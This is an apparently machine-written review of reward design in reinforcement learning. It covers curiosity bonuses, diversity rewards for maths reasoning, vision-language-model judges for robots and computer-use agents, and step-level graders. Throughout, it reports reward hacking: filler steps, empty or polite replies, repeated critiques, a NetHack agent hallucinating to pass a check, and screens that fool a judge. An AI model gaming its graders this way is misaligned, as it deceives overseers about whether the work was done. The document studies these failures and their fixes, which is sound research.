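RND can handle a television that shuffles a few pictures, because the predictor soon learns each one. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead estimates how much of the prediction error is irreducible randomness and discounts it. In a test on grid puzzles, one action filled about half of the agent's view with random values. Agents with ordinary prediction-error curiosity visited far fewer states when this source of noise was present, while agents with the corrected bonus were almost unaffected.

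But a television that never ran out of different pictures could still hold an RND agent forever, as Lidayan and colleagues point out, because every picture really is new. RND may also neglect places where familiar-looking objects behave in unfamiliar ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, once RND agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous states are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience.

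Another option is to reward the agent when the forward model's predictions improve. Pure noise then earns no reward, because the model doesn't get better at predicting it. But these methods tend to need a lot of compute, and the agent can still spend its time learning about things unrelated to the task.

A bonus can also fade too soon. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that RND's bonus disappears as the predictor learns to generalise. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the fading more consistent by having the predictor learn from random samples instead of fixed outputs. Its analysis assumes the samples for different states are independent, which may not hold for states that look alike.

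Better measures of novelty remove particular false positives, such as noise that looks like novelty, but a bonus computed without reference to the task still rewards useful and useless discoveries alike. Lidayan and colleagues distinguish the amount of information an agent has gathered from how much that information helps it earn reward.

### Rewarding diverse reasoning only when it succeeds

One way to bring the task back in is to give the bonus only for successful attempts. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, do this for language models with a method called DIVER. The model writes eight answers to each maths question, and a checker gives each answer a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. DIVER also computes a diversity score *d*, which measures how much an answer differs from the other seven. One version of the score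 compares overlapping word sequences, and another uses the share of formulas that appear in no other answer. A correct answer then earns

$$r' = 1 + \lambda \min(d,\ 0.65)$$

and a wrong answer still earns 0. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and reduce it during training, so the bonus never exceeds 0.065.

They also tried giving the bonus to all answers, or only to wrong ones. Both made responses much longer and sharply reduced test accuracy, because the model could raise its diversity score by writing more. A length penalty limited the length, but accuracy stayed poor. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), which Hu and colleagues cite, deliberately encourages longer responses to promote exploration.

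The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), probably explains how a bonus of at most 0.065 could compete with a reward of 1 for being correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of the eight answers in a group are correct and four are wrong, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are wrong, but four earn a diversity bonus of 0.03 and four earn 0.05, the first four get −1 and the others +1. On a question the model can't solve, training would therefore push it towards unusual wrong answers as strongly as it pushes towards correct answers elsewhere. A cap on the bonus doesn't prevent this, because the division rescales whatever differences remain.

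When only correct answers can earn the bonus, all eight wrong answers earn 0 and none gains an advantage. In a mixed group, a wrong answer can't offset its error by being different. Hu and colleagues also present the bonus as potential-based, a form that should leave the best policy unchanged. But the version that rewarded all answers used the same formula and still failed, so the protection appears to come from restricting the bonus to correct answers.

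DIVER's gains were modest on the first attempt and larger when the model had many attempts. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model for mathematics, DIVER averaged 43.1% across six maths benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for the next-best exploration method. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it solved 48.9% of problems within 32 attempts, compared with 42.2%. DIVER's answers were less varied than those of a GRPO model trained without a diversity bonus, which averaged 40.7%, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement.

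Making the bonus depend on success limits its use when successes are rare. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, all eight answers are wrong in 92% of groups, and those groups contribute nothing to training. The bonus also has no effect when only one answer is correct, because GRPO's rescaling gives that answer a value of about 2.65 whether its reward was 1 or 1.065. The bonus affects training only if at least two answers are correct, which happens in about 0.3% of groups at a 1% success rate and 19% at a 10% success rate. DIVER can therefore help a model find more ways to solve problems it already solves sometimes. In the nine-room maze, agents without a curiosity bonus never reached the goal, so a bonus that depended on success would have stayed at zero.

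## What goes wrong when a learned model judges a robot, game player or computer-use agent?

Unlike a novelty bonus, a critic that judges progress on the task shouldn't reward useless discoveries. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used such a critic, a model of human preferences, to train Atari players and simulated robots. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. With 900, the one-legged robot Hopper learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which it is hard to write a reward by hand. The experiments also showed that the end of an episode can reveal the task, and that a reward model can become outdated while the agent trains.

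### Hidden clues and outdated judges

The constant-reward experiment showed that Hopper can learn to stay upright just because a fall ends the episode. Christiano and colleagues therefore let episodes continue after a fall and replaced the ending with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about. The Atari games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal that it had lost a life or that a game had ended. Training was one continuous episode for the agent, so it couldn't gain reward by delaying the end.

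In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the reward model. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. They explain that the agent's behaviour changes during training, so a model trained only on early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An untrained agent loses most points at Pong, so the early clips may have contained too few winning shots for the model to learn their value.

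Their main method asked people to compare clips throughout training, but less often as training went on. It also trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random, but continuing to collect comparisons was important.

### How vision-language models produce rewards

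People spent between 30 minutes and five hours per task making the comparisons. A vision-language model, which learns from images or videos paired with text, can judge a new task from a written instruction alone.

One way to get a reward from such a model is to measure similarity. The model converts what the agent's camera or screen shows into a list of numbers *u*, and the instruction into another list *v*. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

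$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of the two lists is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The other common way to score an attempt is to give the model a video of it, ask whether the agent completed the task or how far it got, and turn the answer into a number.

Similarity can be high even when the agent hasn't done what the instruction asks. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested this by altering matched pairs of videos and instructions. They played videos backwards, added "do not" to instructions, swapped the order of two steps, and cut off half of a two-step video. The models still gave these mismatched pairs high scores, even though similar ones had served as negative examples in training.

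They then used the scores to train agents in three settings: Montezuma's Revenge, the survival game Crafter, and a Minigrid task in which the agent has to touch objects in several rooms in the right order. A written walkthrough divided each task into instructions. The agent collected similarity rewards for the current instruction until they added up to 2, and then the critic moved on to the next one. If each step scored 0.5, the agent could reach the next instruction after four steps that only looked right. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents received rewards for falling off cliffs.

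One of these critics had a precision of 98% on held-out Crafter data, so only 2% of its rewards there were false positives. An agent trained with it still scored 9.4, compared with 16.8 for an agent with no critic. The held-out data came from expert play, while a learning agent gets into many situations that experts never do. False positives may not explain the whole gap, because the fixed walkthrough was also a poor guide to Crafter. For example, it did not cover what to do when zombies attacked.

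### Are false positives worse than missed successes?

Huang and colleagues argue that rewarding a failure harms learning more than not rewarding a success. To test this without the quirks of a particular vision-language model, they built simulated critics that read the agent's true position in Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a certain door. All agents in this comparison also received the RND novelty bonus.

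With the novelty bonus alone, agents succeeded 100% of the time. A perfect critic kept the success rate at 100% and sped up learning. A critic that also gave small rewards for coming near each target lowered the success rate to 73.3%, partly because an agent falling off a cliff could pass close enough to a target to earn one. A critic that rewarded following the instructions in any order lowered it to 16.7%. Those agents kept pursuing the reward for the last instruction, "walk left to the door", although they needed a key to open it. Completing every step would still have earned the most reward, but the agents didn't learn to do this within the training budget.

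Missed successes are fairly harmless only if the agent has another way to find the goal. Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no critic as the extreme case of missed successes, since it never receives a reward for following an instruction. When a novelty bonus guided exploration, missing every success did less harm than adding false rewards. Without the bonus, agents with no critic failed every time, while agents with the perfect critic succeeded every time.

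In their theoretical argument, Huang and colleagues treat the critic's reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to finishing. A false positive makes a state look closer to the goal than it is, which raises the upper limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. A missed success leaves that limit unchanged. A higher limit doesn't guarantee a worse result, so the main evidence that false positives do more harm comes from the experiments. They acknowledge that their tasks, which have long sequences of steps and very rare rewards, may exaggerate this harm.

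### Rewarding an event once, and less if it is common

Their remedy, BiMI (binary mutual information), rewards each instruction at most once, and only if the similarity passes a high threshold. They set the threshold so that about 90% of known correct examples pass. They also subtract a term for how often the critic reports success:

$$r = \max(y - f,\ 0)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the similarity passes the threshold and 0 if not, and *f* is the share of steps on which the critic judged the instruction fulfilled under the previous version of the policy. If the critic detects "climb the ladder" on 2% of steps, the reward for a detection is 0.98. If it detects this on 60% of steps, which suggests that it is reacting to something else, the reward is 0.40.

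The table shows results for a critic that scores only the latest frame. The scores combine success rates across each game's subtasks, and higher is better.

| Reward added to the task reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| One-time reward | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
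| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Similarity and novelty bonus | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Plain similarity did worse than no critic in every game. The one-time reward scored more than twice as high as plain similarity in Minigrid, and subtracting the frequency term helped further there and in Montezuma's Revenge. Subtracting it hurt in Crafter because common events can still be useful there, such as drinking water, which the player must do repeatedly to survive.

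BiMI clearly repairs much of the damage from false positives, but the evidence for using the critic at all is weaker. In Minigrid, BiMI with the novelty bonus scored only slightly higher than the novelty bonus alone. In Crafter, every agent with a critic did worse than the agent without one. The combination clearly beat the novelty bonus alone only in Montezuma's Revenge.

### A robot that never assembled the nut

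Newer vision-language models can answer questions about a video directly, but they also give false positives. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used the open model Qwen3-VL-8B to judge, from a video and a task description, whether a simulated robot arm had completed a task called Assemble-Nut. During training, the judge's reward rose while true success stayed at zero. The judge often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

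Their method, Demo2Reward, rewrites the instruction instead of retraining the judge. It starts with as few as three demonstrations in which a person or a scripted controller completes the task, with a label for each moment showing whether the task is done yet. Cutting a demonstration off at every possible point produces many short clips, most of which end before success. A second vision-language model reads the current instruction and examples of the judge's mistakes, then proposes a new instruction. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it improves this score:

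$$\text{share of failures rejected} + 0.01 \times \text{share of successes accepted}$$

The score gives little weight to accepted successes, on the view that false positives do more harm than rejected successes. In PickPlace-Can, another simulated task, the judge accepted every success with the original instruction, but also 26.1% of the unfinished clips. With the new instruction, it accepted 68.8% of the successes and none of the unfinished clips, which raised the score from 0.749 to 1.007. However, an instruction that made the judge always answer "no" would have scored 1.000 and given the agent nothing to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues report that the search rarely recovers once it finds such an instruction, so they ran it ten times from different starting points and kept the best result.

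The discovered instructions describe what success looks like, such as a mug being fully under a coffee machine, and list details to ignore. Some describe the scene wrongly, including one that calls a blue stick red, apparently because the gripper affects how the stick looks to the judge. That wording may work well on these videos but fail if the camera or lighting changes, and Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge this risk of overfitting.

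Rejecting every unfinished clip is also limited evidence, because those clips come from demonstrations that were on course to succeed, and an agent in training can fail in ways that no demonstration contains. Training agents with the new instructions gives stronger evidence. Across four simulated tasks, including Assemble-Nut, success rates rose by up to 40%. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, success after 100 episodes was about 20% higher than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a hand-written success check.

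In these training experiments, the judge scored each episode only once, at the end, so the agents with the original instructions learned from false positives rather than accumulating small rewards.

### How accurate are robot graders?

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of 22 vision-language models, the newest from late 2025. Each model rated the final result in 2,831 videos of real robots from 1 (no progress) to 5 (perfect completion). A model's error is the average distance between its ratings and the correct ones, which people had checked. Rating a perfect result 4, for example, is an error of 1.

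| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (lowest ranked) | 1.607 |

Lee and colleagues trained the top-ranked model themselves. The averages also don't show how much error varied between robots and scenes. For example, GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of videos and 1.366 on another. Overrating and underrating count equally in this measure, although overrating a failure creates a false positive.

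Failures are rare in robot data because people mostly record successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created more by changing the instruction paired with a video, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut successful videos short. Without these extra failures, the error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. The error hardly changed on videos from the one robot platform that already supplied real failures.

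They then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward. The table shows how often it succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The judge that raised success on the monkey task to 50% was more accurate on the benchmark, by about a quarter of a rating level, than the one that barely helped. Two tasks with 20 trials each can't establish how closely benchmark error predicts training results in general. But in simulations with several versions of a judge and three tasks, more accurate judges also produced better agents, with a correlation of 0.83.

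Another simulation by Lee and colleagues seems to contradict Huang and colleagues' preference for yes-or-no rewards. Agents learned much faster from a judge trained to give progress scores than from one trained to answer yes or no. The results may differ because of when the agents received the reward. Lee and colleagues gave one score at the end of each episode, so a half-finished attempt earned partial credit only once. In Huang and colleagues' original setup, the agent could collect partial credit repeatedly, step after step. Huang and colleagues' improvement may therefore come as much from giving the reward only once and setting a high threshold as from the yes-or-no format.

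A developer can also train the judge on the agent's own failures. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found an off-the-shelf model too inaccurate to judge tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, so they labelled the robot's real attempts and trained the judge on those. The judge then reviewed videos generated by another model and selected the attempts for which its probability of "yes" exceeded a threshold. The developers could raise this threshold to make the judge stricter. The robot learned to imitate the selected attempts, and its success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points over the original policy. The experiment combined several changes, so it's unclear how much the better judge contributed. Guo and colleagues trained the judge only in the first round, so it could still become less accurate as the robot improved.

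### Correcting a judge of computer use

Tasks for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing typically take 50 to 200 steps, with a single reward at the end, according to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Sometimes a program can check the result, for instance by looking for a web address or a database entry. Many desktop applications offer no such check, so developers may ask a vision-language model to judge the final screen.

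Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, tried to correct for the errors of such a judge. It received only the instruction and the last screenshot. They wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third of them to measure how often the judge was wrong. If *e*₋ is the share of failures it accepts and *e*₊ the share of successes it rejects, the corrected reward is

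$$\hat{r} = \frac{\tilde{r} - e_-}{1 - e_+ - e_-}$$

where *r̃* is 1 if the judge reports success and 0 if not. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes. A "yes" is then worth 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a "no" is worth −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. A failed attempt earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, which averages 0, and a successful one averages 1. On average, the agent receives the reward it would have received from a perfect judge.

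Sumyk and Kosovan trained a separate agent for each operating system and tested it on an existing benchmark:

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| Judge's raw reward | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrected reward | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The corrected reward did best on all three, though only slightly on OSWorld. The gains may come from smoother training rather than from a change in which behaviour earns the most. If the error rates are the same for every attempt, the correction only shifts and stretches the reward, so attempts with a higher average raw reward still have a higher average corrected reward. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such a change makes no difference to their kind of training algorithm in expectation, but that the scale of rewards can affect how well it works in practice.

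This also limits how well the correction can counter exploitation. Suppose an honest approach succeeds half the time, while a trick never succeeds but leaves a screen that the judge accepts 95% of the time. With the error rates above, the honest approach earns an average raw reward of 0.55 and the trick earns 0.95. After correction, they earn 0.50 and 1.07, so the trick's lead grows. This happens because the correction uses the 20% error rate measured on typical failures, and the judge accepts this trick far more often than that. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that error rates may shift as the agent improves and suggest measuring them separately for different kinds of task.

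Asking the judge several times and requiring a unanimous "yes" has a similar weakness. If the errors were independent, three votes would cut the false-positive rate on ordinary failures from 20% to 0.8%, while still accepting 73% of successes. But the trick would pass 86% of the time, and the honest approach would earn only 0.37 on average. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because the same model is judging the same screenshot, and more votes don't help if a screen fools it every time.

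A more direct fix is to label examples of the trick and retrain the judge on them. If the judge then accepts the trick's screen only 10% of the time, the trick earns 0.10 and the honest approach again earns more. But someone has to notice the trick and label it, and the agent may find another. Unanimous voting and error correction take less work, but they mainly help with mistakes that the agent isn't seeking out.

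### A hallucination that passed the game's own check

A hand-written check can also produce false positives, and a learned critic can help an agent find them. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to play NetHack with a reward based on the preferences of a language model, Llama 2, between pairs of short in-game messages, such as "The door opens." A smaller model learned to predict these preferences and supplied the reward. The reward for a message shrank each time it reappeared in an episode, which limited how much the agent could gain by repeating itself. Agents trained on this reward alone scored higher in the game than agents trained on the score itself.

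Klissarov and colleagues then combined the learned reward with the task reward for finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The environment gave a reward of 50 when it detected the Oracle near the player. Earlier agents had made no meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. The agent trained on the combined reward succeeded about 30% of the time, but it almost never went past the first level.

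Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing. The agent then approached a monster and stayed close without attacking, even if the monster attacked first, until the monster looked like the Oracle. The environment's check relied on the monster's appearance, so it marked the task complete.

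The false positive came from the environment's check, not from the reward based on Llama 2's preferences. But the learned reward contributed by teaching the agent to survive long enough to use the trick, which agents trained on the task reward alone never found. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, where two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own produce unwanted behaviour together.

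The trick also depended on details of the learned reward. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the prompt to Llama 2 without changing its meaning much, the agent learned to go down through the dungeon and find the real Oracle. They also corrected the check so that success didn't count while the character was hallucinating. Agents with the combined reward succeeded less often on the corrected task but still did well.

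## How do language models exploit graders that score every reasoning step?

The NetHack agent exploited a flaw in the game's own check. In mathematics, training code can check final answers much more reliably by comparing them with a key. But accuracy can still collapse when developers add scores from a process reward model, which grades every step of a solution.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, finds that step graders have no clear advantage over graders that give the whole solution one score when the scores serve as rewards in training. Researchers had good reason to expect one, because step graders usually choose better when a language model writes many solutions to a problem and a grader picks the best. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Lightman and colleagues' step grader chose a solution with the correct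 answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a whole-solution grader.

### Filler steps that earn reward

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an early close study of this failure. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths questions with known answers. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5. A step grader also scored each step between 0 and 1, and the training code added these scores to the total.

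To label steps for the grader, a larger model continued each partial solution eight times. A step counted as correct if at least one continuation from it reached the right answer. This method doesn't distinguish useful steps from steps that do nothing, because a step that does nothing leaves the answer as reachable as before.

Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.58%. Adding the step scores to that reward cut accuracy to 11.16% after one pass through the training questions.

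The solutions had become much longer, with many more steps. For a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, the model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps included "Step ready" and "Step nothing", which scored 0.12 and 0.13. Some steps were a single word or an emoji. The solution's return was 146.42, of which a correct answer could have contributed at most 5.

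If a step is supposed to make progress, the high scores for empty headings are false positives. The low scores aren't false positives, since the grader rated "Step nothing" close to the bottom of its scale. But even a score of 0.13 rewards the model for adding another step, because it gets zero for stopping.

Gao and colleagues also tried a grader that scores the whole solution once. Accuracy was 30.57%, almost the same as without the grader. They suggest that such a grader adds little when the training code already checks whether the answer is right.

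### Clip and Delta

Their first remedy, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold η from each step score and then replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step can now lose reward but never gain any. With a suitable threshold, most steps get zero reward and only low-scoring ones get a penalty.

The second remedy, *Delta*, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. In a solution with *K* steps, the last step gets no step reward, because the check on the final answer already covers it:

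$$r'_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_k & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

When the rewards are summed, every score after the first is either added once and subtracted once or left out, so the total is the first step's score no matter how many steps follow.

Suppose a five-step solution receives scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90. Under Delta, its rewards are 0.05, 0.20, −0.15, 0.85 and 0, which add up to 0.95. Under Clip with η = 0.8, only the third step scores below the threshold, and it receives a reward of −0.10. The table shows the effect of adding ten filler steps at the end.

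| Solution | Raw scores | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 4.30 | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| Five steps and ten fillers scored 0.20 | 6.30 | −6.10 | 0.95 |
| Five steps and ten fillers scored 0.95 | 13.80 | −0.10 | 0.95 |

With raw scores, a correct five-step solution earns a total of 9.30, including 5 for its answer, while a wrong solution with ten high-scoring filler steps earns 13.80. With Clip, low-scoring filler lowers the total and high-scoring filler adds nothing. With Delta, neither kind raises the total, although Delta subtracts in the opposite order from potential-based shaping and doesn't carry the same guarantee.

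With raw scores, an early step gets credit for all the filler that follows it. Delta also removes this credit, because the step rewards starting from any step before the last add up to that step's own score.

### A small gain over the answer key

The table shows the percentage of MATH test problems solved. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, while sampling picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

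| Reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Answer and raw step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Answer and standardised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Answer and standardised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Answer and Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Answer and Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
| Answer, Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

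Clip and Delta clearly prevent the collapse, but the case for using a step grader at all is weaker. With greedy decoding, the best combination scored 0.86 percentage points higher than training on answers alone, Delta scored 0.10 points higher, and Clip scored slightly lower. Gao and colleagues report one figure per method, so these differences could be partly due to chance variation between training runs.

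They also tried the combination on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Compared with training on answers alone, the change in greedy accuracy ranged from −0.42 to +0.68 points. Sampling accuracy improved for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, which is better evidence that the step scores helped.

### Why length penalties and averages can still favour repetition

Gao and colleagues tested other remedies on solutions they had padded themselves. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step, or repeated the final sentence, "The answer is: 110". A remedy failed if the padded solution received a higher reward than the original.

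A per-step penalty failed in all three cases, at least when there was enough repetition. In the worked example, with a penalty of 0.5 per step, each filler step scored 0.95 would still add 0.45. A penalty of 0.95 would remove that gain, but the original five steps would then total −0.45.

Dividing the total score by the number of steps stopped nonsense and repeated middle steps from raising the score, but it failed when the final sentence was repeated often enough. Averaging removes the reward for length, but the model can still raise the average by repeating its highest-scoring steps. The five original steps average 0.86. Adding ten steps that each score 0.95 raises the average to 0.92, while adding ten that each score 0.20 lowers it to 0.42.

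Standardising the scores (subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation) only delayed the collapse. A step that scores above the mean still earns a positive reward, so a model can presumably gain by repeating it.

Another approach is to ask the grader to look for circular reasoning. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that "farm" partial credit by repeating early steps of a calculus problem. A solution loses 0.3 if the grader flags it as circular and it never reaches the exact answer. It loses another 0.5 if it has no final answer, but the total can't fall below zero. A model would still gain from repetition if it added more than 0.3 in partial credit, or if the grader failed to flag it.

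### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Clip and Delta change the scores but still add them up. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that the addition itself is the main cause of the hacking. When developers use a step grader to choose among finished solutions, they commonly judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, since one error can ruin the answer. Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, uses the same rule in training. If *w* is the lowest-scoring of *n* steps, the return credited to step *t* is

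$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \ldots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. The five-step solution above is therefore worth 0.70, the score of its worst step. Adding ten filler steps that each score 0.95 leaves it at 0.70, and adding ten that each score 0.20 lowers it to 0.20.

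In practice, PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted average that gives low scores much more weight:

$$r'_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\, r_i$$

Cheng and colleagues set *T* to 0.1. The five-step solution then scores about 0.77, and adding ten filler steps that score 0.95 each raises this to about 0.83. Padding can still raise the score slightly, but the score is a weighted average, so it can never exceed the highest step score.

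A real solution with three planning steps and six solving steps shows the difference between summing the step scores and using the minimum form. With summed scores, the planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solving steps received negative credit. One of those solving steps had a grader score of 0.90, but its credit was negative because errors followed it. Training on this example would make the model plan more and solve less. With the minimum form, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most negative credit.

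Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, collapsed at step 25 when the step scores were summed. By step 80, the model's average across five maths benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum form, the average reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from rewarding correct answers alone. Methods that used the grader with the minimum form also matched the answer-only model's accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many training steps.

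The minimum form also failed at about step 270, when the grader's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of hacking in every run that relied on the grader alone. The 49.3% comes from the best version of the model saved during training, so a developer would need another test to know which version to keep.

### Planning without solving, one giant step and "Thank you"

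Cheng and colleagues describe three ways their models exploited the grader. In one, the model planned without solving. For a trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps about which identities to use and never calculated the answer. The planning steps scored well, and when the scores were summed, the model could gain more by writing them than by attempting a calculation it might get wrong.

Another model put its whole solution into one step. The training code treated a blank line as the end of a step, so the model stopped writing blank lines. The cause was an adjustment that subtracted the average step reward of the model's other solutions once for every step. If two solutions each have a total reward of 0.7 and the adjustment is 0.1 per step, a ten-step solution ends up with −0.3 and a one-step solution with 0.6. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by applying the adjustment per token and dividing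 by a fixed maximum length, so the number of steps no longer affected the result.

The most common exploit under the minimum form was to give no solution. The model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The grader scores each step using only the question and the text so far. It can't detect that no solution follows, so it may wrongly give a positive score to a polite remark that contains no mistake.

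Scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step may also favor short, harmless replies. An extra step can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so a single harmless sentence is safer than ten steps of algebra. Using the minimum removes the incentive to pad that summed scores create, but it can encourage the model to attempt less.

### Giving a tenth of the problems known answers

Cheng and colleagues then gave the training code correct answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems. The grader scored the steps on all 8,000, and a correct final answer earned an extra reward on the 800. Training with the minimum form became about as stable as training on answers alone, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose to 53.3%.

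That is 5 points above the model trained only on answers, but 4.5 of those points come from one competition benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. The combination also had the highest average for the other two models, so the benefit doesn't depend on AMC23 alone. But the summed scores collapsed at step 25 with or without known answers.

The danger returned when Cheng and colleagues doubled the grader's step rewards in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model. Training collapsed at step 365. Until shortly before the collapse, only wrong solutions had been highly repetitive. At step 361, some long, repetitive solutions also ended in the right answer, so the answer check rewarded them. Accuracy fell sharply within five updates.

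Cheng and colleagues tried withholding the reward for correct answers from these repetitive solutions. Their detector looked for repeated stretches of text, so the model learned to repeat itself in slightly different words. The step grader might have caught this, but its training data contained no such repetition.

### Repeated critiques and repeated actions

Graders can fail in the same way during training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to compare two responses, write a critique and name the better response. Because there are only two choices, a model can choose correctly for bad reasons. In existing models, 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore added a reward for critiques that resembled human ones.

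The first reward was *recall*, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. Making extra points could never lower this score, so the model made far too many. Its training reward rose, but its benchmark results got worse.

They then used the F1 score, which combines recall *R* with *precision* *P*, the share of the model's points that match a human point:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

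Irrelevant points now lower the score. But in longer training runs, the model began to repeat critiques. Its responses became very long, and the reward for critiques rose while the reward for choosing the better response fell.

Repetition can raise the F1 score if the scorer counts each copy separately. Suppose the human critic made two points, and the model made one of them plus one wrong point. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so F1 is 0.5. Wang and colleagues gave the reward only for scores above 0.5, so this critique gets none. If the model writes its correct point nine times, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64, and the critique gets the full reward.

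The fix was to instruct the model that computes the similarity to check for repeated arguments first. This targets the observed trick, but it depends on that model detecting repeated arguments, including reworded ones.

Agents that use tools can exploit these graders by repeating actions instead of sentences. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that a judge rewarded for good working habits, such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, the agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. After the 30th update, the process reward for these habits rose while the outcome reward for the final result fell.

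Reducing the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely fixed the problem. The agent then averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 for an agent that never received a process reward. The temporary reward encouraged longer reasoning and more reflection but hardly changed the scores.

*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns of a similar trick in agents that run commands. If a judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, an agent can earn that reward by rerunning the same test without fixing anything. As a safeguard, the paper proposes automatic checks that subtract 1 for behaviour such as consecutive repetition and never add a reward.

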